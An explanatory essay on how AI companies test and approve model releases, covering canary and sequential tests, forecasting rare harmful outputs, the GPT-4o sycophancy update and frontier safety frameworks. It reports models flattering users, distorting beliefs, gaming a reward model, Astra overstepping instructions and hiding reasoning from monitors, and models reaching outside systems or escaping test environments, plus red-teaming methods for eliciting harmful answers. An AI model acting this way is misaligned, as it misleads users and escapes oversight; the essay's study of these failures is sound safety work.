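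For comparisons, statisticians multiply the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of conversations per person and *r* measures, from 0 to 1, how similar one person's conversations are. With ten conversations each and an *r* of 0.5, a team needs 5.5 times as many conversations. It can avoid much of this problem by counting affected people instead of conversations. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes a similar approach in streaming companies' canary tests, which use the device as the unit even though each device may report many errors.

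### Checking the results every day

An engineer who checks a canary every morning and stops it at the first significant result is more likely to be misled by chance. With an ordinary 5% test, five evenly spaced checks raise the risk of a false alarm to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. Testing only at the planned end would avoid this, but a bad version would keep harming users until then.

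Sequential tests let engineers check the results as often as they like. In a simple version, an engineer wants to know whether the failure rate is 2 per 100,000 conversations instead of the usual 1, and keeps a score that starts at 1. Each failure doubles the score, since a failure is twice as likely under the higher rate. Each conversation without a failure lowers it very slightly, and 100,000 in a row would cut it by 63%. The engineer stops the canary if the score reaches 20. If the rate is still 1 per 100,000, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the canary runs.

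Five failures in the first 47,000 conversations would stop the canary. If the failure rate had doubled, the test would take 800,000 to 900,000 conversations on average, but it would stop a much worse version far sooner. This form of the test assumes that the engineer already knows the old rate. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops tests that compare the counts from several versions directly, so that engineers can end a harmful canary as soon as possible.

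A sequential test lets a team look at the results at any time, but it can need more data than a test with one fixed end date when the difference is no larger than the team planned for. It could also run indefinitely on a version that is fine, so *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) adds a rule for accepting a version that is close enough to the old one. This rule gives developers a maximum sample size in advance. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models* shortens canaries further by adjusting for other information about the devices.

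### Why traffic cannot replace time

After a week at full traffic, the example service has had 700 million conversations with the new version, but nobody has used it for more than seven days. A harm that takes 30 days of use to develop cannot have appeared yet. Moving from 1% to 100% of traffic adds users but does not shorten the 30 days.

In drug safety, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends different calculations depending on whether exposure is measured in patients or patient-years. Even patient-years can mislead, because the total doesn't show how long each person took the drug. A thousand people who take a drug for a month and 83 people who take it for a year both contribute about 83 patient-years, but only the smaller group can reveal a side effect that takes six months to develop.

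*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that a short test of a chatbot can mislead. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 adults had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

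In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. On the trend Kirk and colleagues fitted, the gap would still have been more than 9 points after five sessions, so a one-week test would have made the warm versions look considerably more appealing than they turned out to be.

Participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. After the month, those who had used a warm version were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used a cold one. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this inclination.

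Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who increasingly wanted the AI while liking it less. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. The pattern is only a possible early sign of dependence, and the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health. The comparison between a month of use and a single conversation is weaker than the comparison between warm and cold versions, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single-conversation study.

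Detecting an effect of one person in 23 takes about 1,500 people per group by the usual sample-size calculation. The example service starts that many conversations in under two seconds but would still need four weeks to get the answer.

Other evidence points in a similar direction, but there is less of it than the number of papers suggests, because three of them draw on one 28-day trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily. The trial assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026). *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that among people assigned personal topics, preference for support from humans fell by 10.3% and preference for support from AI rose by 11.6%. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found that people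 who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the trial more emotionally dependent on it. But participants largely decided how long to talk, so dependence may have caused the heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the reported changes in loneliness could reflect the season or the holidays.

An earlier seven-day study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), had more positive results. People felt less lonely after a conversation than before it, although the benefit shrank over the week. Loneliness also fell from day to day in the control group, at least as fast as among chatbot users, perhaps because people found the daily check-ins comforting. A company that ran only this test could reasonably conclude that its chatbot helped in the moment, but would learn nothing about attachment after a month.

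Longer studies have trouble keeping their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) examined how people described their relationships with chatbots in two surveys. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots at the second survey, the number describing some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. That comparison leaves out anyone who had tired of chatbots and stopped using them.

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up people from a five-week trial of social and emotional AI use. The trial had found no rise in dependency. A year later, the 69 people who had been told to use AI this way did not differ detectably from the 45 who had carried on as normal. This is reassuring, but groups this small can reliably reveal only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The 35 people who did not return were also younger and more impulsive,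 and 74% had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. The follow-up may therefore have missed the people most likely to be harmed.

People's reasons for using AI did predict problematic use a year later. Those who had used it at least partly for company or to escape their problems later scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale, though only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint. Suh and colleagues suggest treating these motives as an early warning. A company could ask about them within days of a release, but it would learn only which users to follow, not whether the new model had left them worse off.

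The randomised evidence shows that a month of use can change attachment and preferences. It does not show lasting harm to the average user, and it provides little information about the small number of people at greatest risk. To find out more, a company could keep a few thousand consenting users on the new version, and a similar group on the old one, for a month or longer. Doing this before every release would add at least a month to the release cycle. If the company released the model to everyone else in the meantime, the results could still prompt a rollback or improve the next model, but would come too late to stop the release. The company would also have to keep both versions running throughout the test, even if it replaced its main model every few weeks.

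### Forecasting failures before they happen

For failures that are rare but quick, a company may not have to wait until users experience them. An ordinary test asks each question once and records whether the answer was bad, so a thousand good answers give the same result whether the model came close to failing many times or never did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), work done mainly at Anthropic, captures this difference by measuring each prompt's "elicitation probability", the probability that the prompt will produce a particular bad answer, even if the model did not give that answer in the test.

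They then estimate how high this probability will be for the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. They convert each probability *P* into a score, −ln(−ln *P*), and take the ten highest scores from the test. Through these they fit a straight line:

ln(share of prompts with a higher score) = *a* × score + *b*

Extending the line to a share of 1/*n* gives a forecast for the riskiest of *n* prompts. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values such as record floods. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow the Gumbel distribution, which gives a nearly straight line on this scale.

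For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 test prompts each have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ of producing the failure, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of prompts grows tenfold, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Running each of the original 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have produced no failures.

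Even if no single prompt is very risky, the risk adds up over many conversations. Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one failure by multiplying the chances that each prompt goes well and subtracting the result from 1. This is the formula behind the rule of three, except that each prompt has its own probability of failure.

To test the method, they had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Underestimates are the more dangerous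 mistake for a company deciding whether to release a model, and the simpler method underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often different system prompts would make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions, but only in multiple-choice questions. Those answers may be a poor guide to how the model acts when working freely.

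The method assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive after release. Past conversations could supply realistic prompts, and forecasting might help with failures too rare for a replay to measure. But attackers will change their requests once they learn what works. The forecasts also depend on just ten prompts, so an unlucky sample can change the slope of the line. Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts over up to three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test prompts to one day's traffic at the example service would require five, and nobody has shown that the line stays straight that far.

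Finding a bad answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adjusting its internal activity so that it refuses less often. They then sample answers from the copy and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose the copy gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and the original is a thousand times less likely to write each of them. The estimated risk for the original is then 1 in 10,000. In 500 samples, the copy would produce about 50 harmful answers, while the original would probably produce none.

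Their estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match those from ordinary sampling. They also put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them on a single attempt, but to 74% at least once when each request was tried 10,000 times.

Small changes in wording had a large effect on the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A safety team that tests only one phrasing of each dangerous request may therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

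Angell and colleagues then used the estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. If *F* is the share of test requests whose risk is below some limit, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds it is 1 − *F*ⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but this was a much easier test than the one Jones and colleagues used. The split was random, so rewordings of the same request could appear on both sides. The calculation also does not extend the curve beyond the observed data, so if no test request exceeds the limit, *F* equals 1 and the predicted chance of exceeding it is zero, however many new requests there are.

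Importance sampling requires a level of access to the model that its developer has but most outside evaluators do not. The estimates also depend on the accuracy of the judge that labels answers as harmful. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering. They suggest extending the method to whole conversations by simulating the user, as Nubank does.

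## A/B tests and what users approve of

A team can count rare failures only if it knows what to look for. A/B tests usually measure whether people like the new version and keep using it. These reactions are far more common than rare failures, and a large service can measure them within days, but they can mislead, as they did with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users.

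### What random assignment shows

If a computer assigns users to the old or new version at random, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including their ages and how many have exams that week. If the group with the new version then sends more messages, and the difference is too large to be chance, the new version must have caused it. A company cannot be sure of that if it compares people who chose the new version with people who didn't.

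But this helps only with outcomes that someone records. Suppose the new version makes people more likely to quarrel with their families. The two groups will then differ in how often they quarrel, but a company that records only ratings and visits won't see the difference.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tests the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta typically gives the new model to 10% of traffic and compares it for a week with another 10% on the current model. Engineers measure "breadth", the share of the test period in which the average user was active, and "depth", the average amount of use among people who used the product. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch in July 2024 improved on the previous one, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

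Depth is hard to interpret because it leaves out people who never used the product, and the new model can change who those people are. Suppose 50 of 100 people on the old model send 20 messages each. On the new model, 50 people do the same and ten more send two messages each. Depth falls from 20 messages per user to 17, although nobody used the product less. Reporting breadth as well, as Meta does, helps reveal this.

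An A/B test also measures the combined effect of all the changes in an update. Separating the effects of five changes would take 32 versions, one for each combination. Live tests can need millions of users and several weeks, according to *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), so companies first use offline tests to choose a few candidates to try on real users.

### What ratings and visits measure

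OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons in which a user picks the better of two replies, and patterns of use. All are easy to collect, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

A thumbs-up is less reliable. Nie and colleagues found that people often rate the final answer but not a clarifying question that came before it, so a model trained to predict ratings scores long answers above clarifying questions. People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, which trains the model to score flattery highly. Meta decided to use predicted ratings only to help select training examples, and not directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

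Return visits are ambiguous too. A user may come back because an earlier answer was useful, because it was wrong, or because they find it hard to stop using the model.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested whether people approve of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them too readily. The researchers found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic models left people less inclined to behave considerately towards others. Yet people rated these models' answers as better, trusted the models more and were more willing to use them again, so an ordinary A/B test would have favoured the sycophantic version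 despite this effect. The study measured intentions, which people may not act on.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024. Each combined many small changes to training. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One change added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals that score the model's replies during reinforcement learning.

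Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small shift in how the reward signals are weighted can be enough to favor flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the score, the honest reply wins 7.4 to 6.6, but at 40% the flattering reply wins 7.2 to 6.8.

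The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

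Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a more critical account, based on a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores on users. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return every day when using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

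OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. If the employees are right, the team had identified the problem more precisely than "slightly off" suggests. Many interviewees were anonymous, but several agreed on the main points.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it began rolling back the release.

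The version OpenAI restored, released in late March and known as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman complained about "the last couple of" updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. If GG was also the control in the A/B test, which seems likely, the test compared a flattering model with a more flattering one, and even a perfect comparison would not have shown that the control was already too flattering.

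### Why more users would not have helped

People in OpenAI's test apparently did like HH more, so the test was right about what it measured. OpenAI's problem was therefore not low statistical power (the chance that a test detects a real difference), which adding users can fix.

Suppose 71% of ratings for a flattering version of a model are positive, compared with 70% for an honest version. With 1,000 ratings of each, the flattering version will score higher about 69% of the time. With 10,000 it will score higher about 94% of the time, and with 100,000 almost always. A larger sample makes the company more certain that people prefer the flattering version, and therefore more likely to release it.

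A longer test might have helped. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may enjoy compliments at first but find them irritating after many repetitions. That could partly explain why testers liked a model that many users hated within days, though people who complain in public also differ from the average user. OpenAI has not said how long the test ran.

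*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes the common view that sycophancy comes from data on people's preferences. But even if flattery had entered GPT-4o some other way, an A/B test that rewarded approval would still have helped select the flattering candidate.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and, in some cases, an opt-in alpha test.

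Testing has improved most. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported significant advances in reducing sycophancy. It then made GPT-5 warmer in response to complaints and said internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how the new compliments, such as "Good question", differed from flattery. In October the company added tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

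*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit, found that GPT-5 in the ChatGPT interface was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and disagreed with users more, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply. When the auditors compared GPT-5's results through OpenAI's developer interface in October 2025 with those from a test in August, the pattern had completely reversed, while GPT-4o's results were roughly the same. A good score at launch may therefore not describe the model people are using two months later.

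A single sycophancy score can also hide problems, because researchers use the term for several different faults. One test in *Don't Blame The Preferences* measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, another measures how often it repeats the user's political or philosophical opinions, and a third measures emotional validation and reluctance to challenge the user's assumptions. A model could become much better at defending correct answers and still side with every user who describes a quarrel with a colleague.

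The best evidence that behaviour can now block a launch is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. But Astra overstepped its instructions, which is a more obvious danger than flattery, so the decision does not show what OpenAI would do about another flattering model that users rate highly. Examples of opt-in alphas for ordinary users are harder to find. OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners, but partners using a model for work are unlikely to ask it for personal advice, such as whether to end a marriage.

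OpenAI remained under commercial pressure. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that listed a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year among its goals. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that a group of 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026. By that autumn eight states were suing the company over ChatGPT's safety, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. The demand for records could reveal test results that OpenAI has never published, though it does not prove wrongdoing.

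### Setting limits on harm in advance

A company can measure harm in the same A/B test that measures approval, and set a limit on it beforehand. Suppose 4% of the old version's replies are sycophantic and the team sets a limit of 4.4% for the new one. The test finds 4.2%, with a margin of error of 0.5 percentage points. The true figure could be as high as 4.7%, so the team has not yet shown that the new version is within the limit, even if the difference between the versions is not statistically significant. Requiring the whole range to be below 4.4% prevents a company from passing by running a test too small to detect an increase.

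Averages are a poor basis for such limits when the harm falls on a few people. If one user in 500 loses 20 points on a 100-point scale of wellbeing, the average falls by only 0.04 points. The team should count how many people in each group became much worse off.

Meta has tried a preset limit, though for a different purpose. During development, a reward model (trained to predict which reply people will prefer) compares each new version's replies with those of the previous version. For Meta's twelfth version, it scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, but only 43.7% on conversations from inside the company. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to write replies that scored well with the reward model but didn't please people. Nie and colleagues then set a limit of 65% on the rate at which the reward model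 favored the new replies. The next three versions stayed within it, and engagement rose again.

Three versions are not much evidence, and the limit protects engagement rather than users' welfare. But it gives engineers a reason to distrust a result that looks too good. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder to dismiss a bad result. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI first saw the figure for a forecast rise in sexual content and then decided that the rise did not matter.

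Teams can set limits only on harms they measure. In March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI leaders received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was then searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations but not for signs of psychological distress.

### Keeping some users on the old version

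A company can look for slower effects by keeping a random group of users on the old version for months. Every few weeks it could survey this group and a similar group that gets the updates, asking about sleep, loneliness and time with friends. It should include people who have stopped using the product.

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, much of the warm chatbots' early appeal wore off, which a one-week A/B test would have missed. Engagement with Meta's characters rose over nine months, but Nie and colleagues could not attribute all of the rise to better models, because each A/B test covered only one week and one update. A longer comparison, with one group of users kept on the first public model throughout, could have shown the combined effect of the updates.

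OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, restored it for paying customers after protests, and kept it available for months before retiring it in February 2026. Comparing the two models' users during those months could not show how each model affected people, because customers who wanted GPT-4o had to choose it from a menu. If they turned out to be lonelier than other users, nobody could tell whether the model had made them lonely or lonely people had chosen it.

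Long comparisons raise an ethical problem. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, so randomly keeping people on GPT-4o would have denied some of them a safer model. A company would have to give both groups any urgent safety fix, which makes the old version a less stable baseline. It would also have to ask about more than satisfaction, because someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it. This applies even to long-term user satisfaction, which OpenAI promised in 2025 to give much more weight.

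### Having experts read a sample

Experts can notice faults in replies that users like. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health specialists on an update to GPT-5 released in October 2025. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards for conversations with people in distress. OpenAI wrote those standards and measured the improvement itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o, but found that it could not recognise harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Reviewers therefore need to read whole conversations as well as single replies.

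After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure is alarming, but it does not show how many of them would have been ill anyway. If experts reviewed random samples of conversations from both sides of an A/B test, without knowing which version wrote the replies, any clear difference between the samples would be an effect of the update. GPT-4o's testers could also have weighed such a difference against the favourable ratings.

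### Are users the best judges?

Overruling users can be arrogant, because they know their own lives better than a reviewer does and many recognise flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who asked other chatbots the same question, or pretended to be somebody else, and caught ChatGPT flattering them. Users also exposed the April update within days.

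They did so by complaining in words about a model they could compare with the previous one. Users give a thumbs-up to a single reply, often before they have acted on it. The objection therefore supports asking users better questions, some of them weeks later, more strongly than it supports trusting the usual A/B test.

Some users are also in a poor position to judge. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort people's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-ups than average. Some people who sent messages written by Claude regretted it at once, but most of those who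 had acted on false beliefs that Claude encouraged still held them, so they had no reason to give a bad rating.

Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings may partly reflect a genuine wish to let someone else decide, which an adult is entitled to do. But the user is not always the only person affected. If a chatbot persuades a man that his wife is entirely to blame for their quarrels, he may give it a thumbs-up, and the rating won't include his wife's view.

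GPT-4o's retirement showed how hard these judgments can be. Brandon Estrella, a marketer, said the model had talked him out of suicide and that getting rid of it was "evil", according to Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*. The same month, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. Neither Estrella's account nor the lawsuits can show whether GPT-4o prevented more crises than it caused. A large randomised comparison that counted crises might have shown this, but OpenAI's A/B test measured ratings and visits instead.

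## Who approves a release, and how long approval takes

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision on whether to release a powerful new model. Other people test it, write reports and make recommendations, and a board can sometimes step in. These formal procedures cover only catastrophic risks, so they don't apply to a model that flatters its users, like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released despite some testers' doubts.

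### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework sets two capability levels in each area, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development.

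Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and can ask for slower evaluations such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause harm, the protections against each, how well they work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the protections inadequate and propose changes.

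The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the final decision and can do so without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster". Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. This arrangement makes clear who is responsible but gives the advisers little leverage over a chief executive who wants to launch.

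OpenAI does a full review of every frontier model it plans to release, major new agents, and changes that make the existing reports out of date, such as publishing the weights. Incremental updates get a full review only if their capabilities have risen unexpectedly sharply, so many updates skip it. This makes sense for biological weapons, because a prompt edit that shortens answers does not add to a model's knowledge of chemistry. But such an edit can still make a model worse at programming, as one of Anthropic's did, and people outside the full review have to catch that.

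OpenAI has since added to this procedure. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after Astra neared the Critical level for cyberattacks. The 2025 version called for halting development at that level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could move from sandboxed research to use by staff, and another before it went to outsiders. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. It says the advisory group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear how often the group does.

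OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's eventual aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind engineers make in aviation and nuclear power.

Such an argument might include claims like the four that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes them: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and their reasoning would reveal an attempt. A reviewer can look for evidence against each claim, which is harder with a single test score. The fourth claim looks the weakest for Astra, which is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

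### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide together whether to release a model. Their main evidence is a Risk Report, which in-house experts write and separate internal reviewers criticise. Anthropic publishes a report covering all its public models every three to six months, rather than for each release. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it publishes a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. Smaller updates go out under the existing report.

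Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, normally see the report after the executives have approved it. Both must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The extra approval is a good safeguard here, since a company under competitive pressure will find that argument very attractive.

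Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, calls the first condition "a very high bar". Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so a model may well be in use before their comments appear. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the choice of reviewers, but Anthropic still does not need the trust's approval for an ordinary release.

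The policy commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such a case and Anthropic cannot. Outside these situations, Anthropic argues, a pause by one careful developer could let the least careful ones set the pace. The argument has some force, but every developer can make it at the same time. Anthropic also admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

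OpenAI has a similar clause that lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. But OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than that developer.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case once a model reaches a "critical capability level". An internal governance body must find the case adequate before Google releases the model to the public. Google does not name an individual who has the final say, so outsiders have a harder time knowing whom to hold responsible.

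### Deciding, and waiting for evidence

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy sets a minimum testing period or a deadline for the decision. People who complain that approval is slow may mean the time spent testing, fixing what the tests found, or deciding whether to release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates these when it reviews medical devices. Its target for the most common type of application is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the manufacturer. AI developers rarely publish anything comparable.

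The fictional company with the almond cake spent 18 days on early access, the A/B test and the traffic ramp. Suppose it also needed five approvals that took half a day each. Approvals would then take up two and a half of about 20 days, and making them instant would shorten the process by only 12%. But if all five requests went to a committee that met once a week, each would wait three and a half days on average, and the whole process would take more than 35 days. The company could then save a lot of time by having the committee meet more often, without cutting any tests.

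In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, and one of the model's testers told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. In its Preparedness Framework, published a few days later, OpenAI wrote that frequent releases required evaluations that could keep up.

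Automation gets testers faster answers to questions they have already thought of, but it helps much less if a tester needs two months to think of the right question.

Outside testers still get little time before some launches. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. The embedded evaluators have much longer, but they study training and internal use rather than approving a particular launch. OpenAI's releases may be slower than they were in 2025, but we can't infer from this how many days its testers now get with a finished model.

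### Pauses and a withheld release

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that point, while researchers used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards.

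Engineering seems to have taken up most of this time. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), after the attack OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then built a more secure way to run code and assessed workloads one by one before letting them resume. In mid-August many workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI was giving priority to safety and alignment work. OpenAI admitted that the changes had caused significant costs and delays. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

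Anthropic initially drew the opposite conclusion from similar events. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, after someone mistakenly gave them an internet connection. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they had not broken out of their test environment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. Neither company had a rule that settled whether to pause, so people had to weigh the evidence.

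Anthropic later imposed a six-week delay on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for new frontier models. It said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

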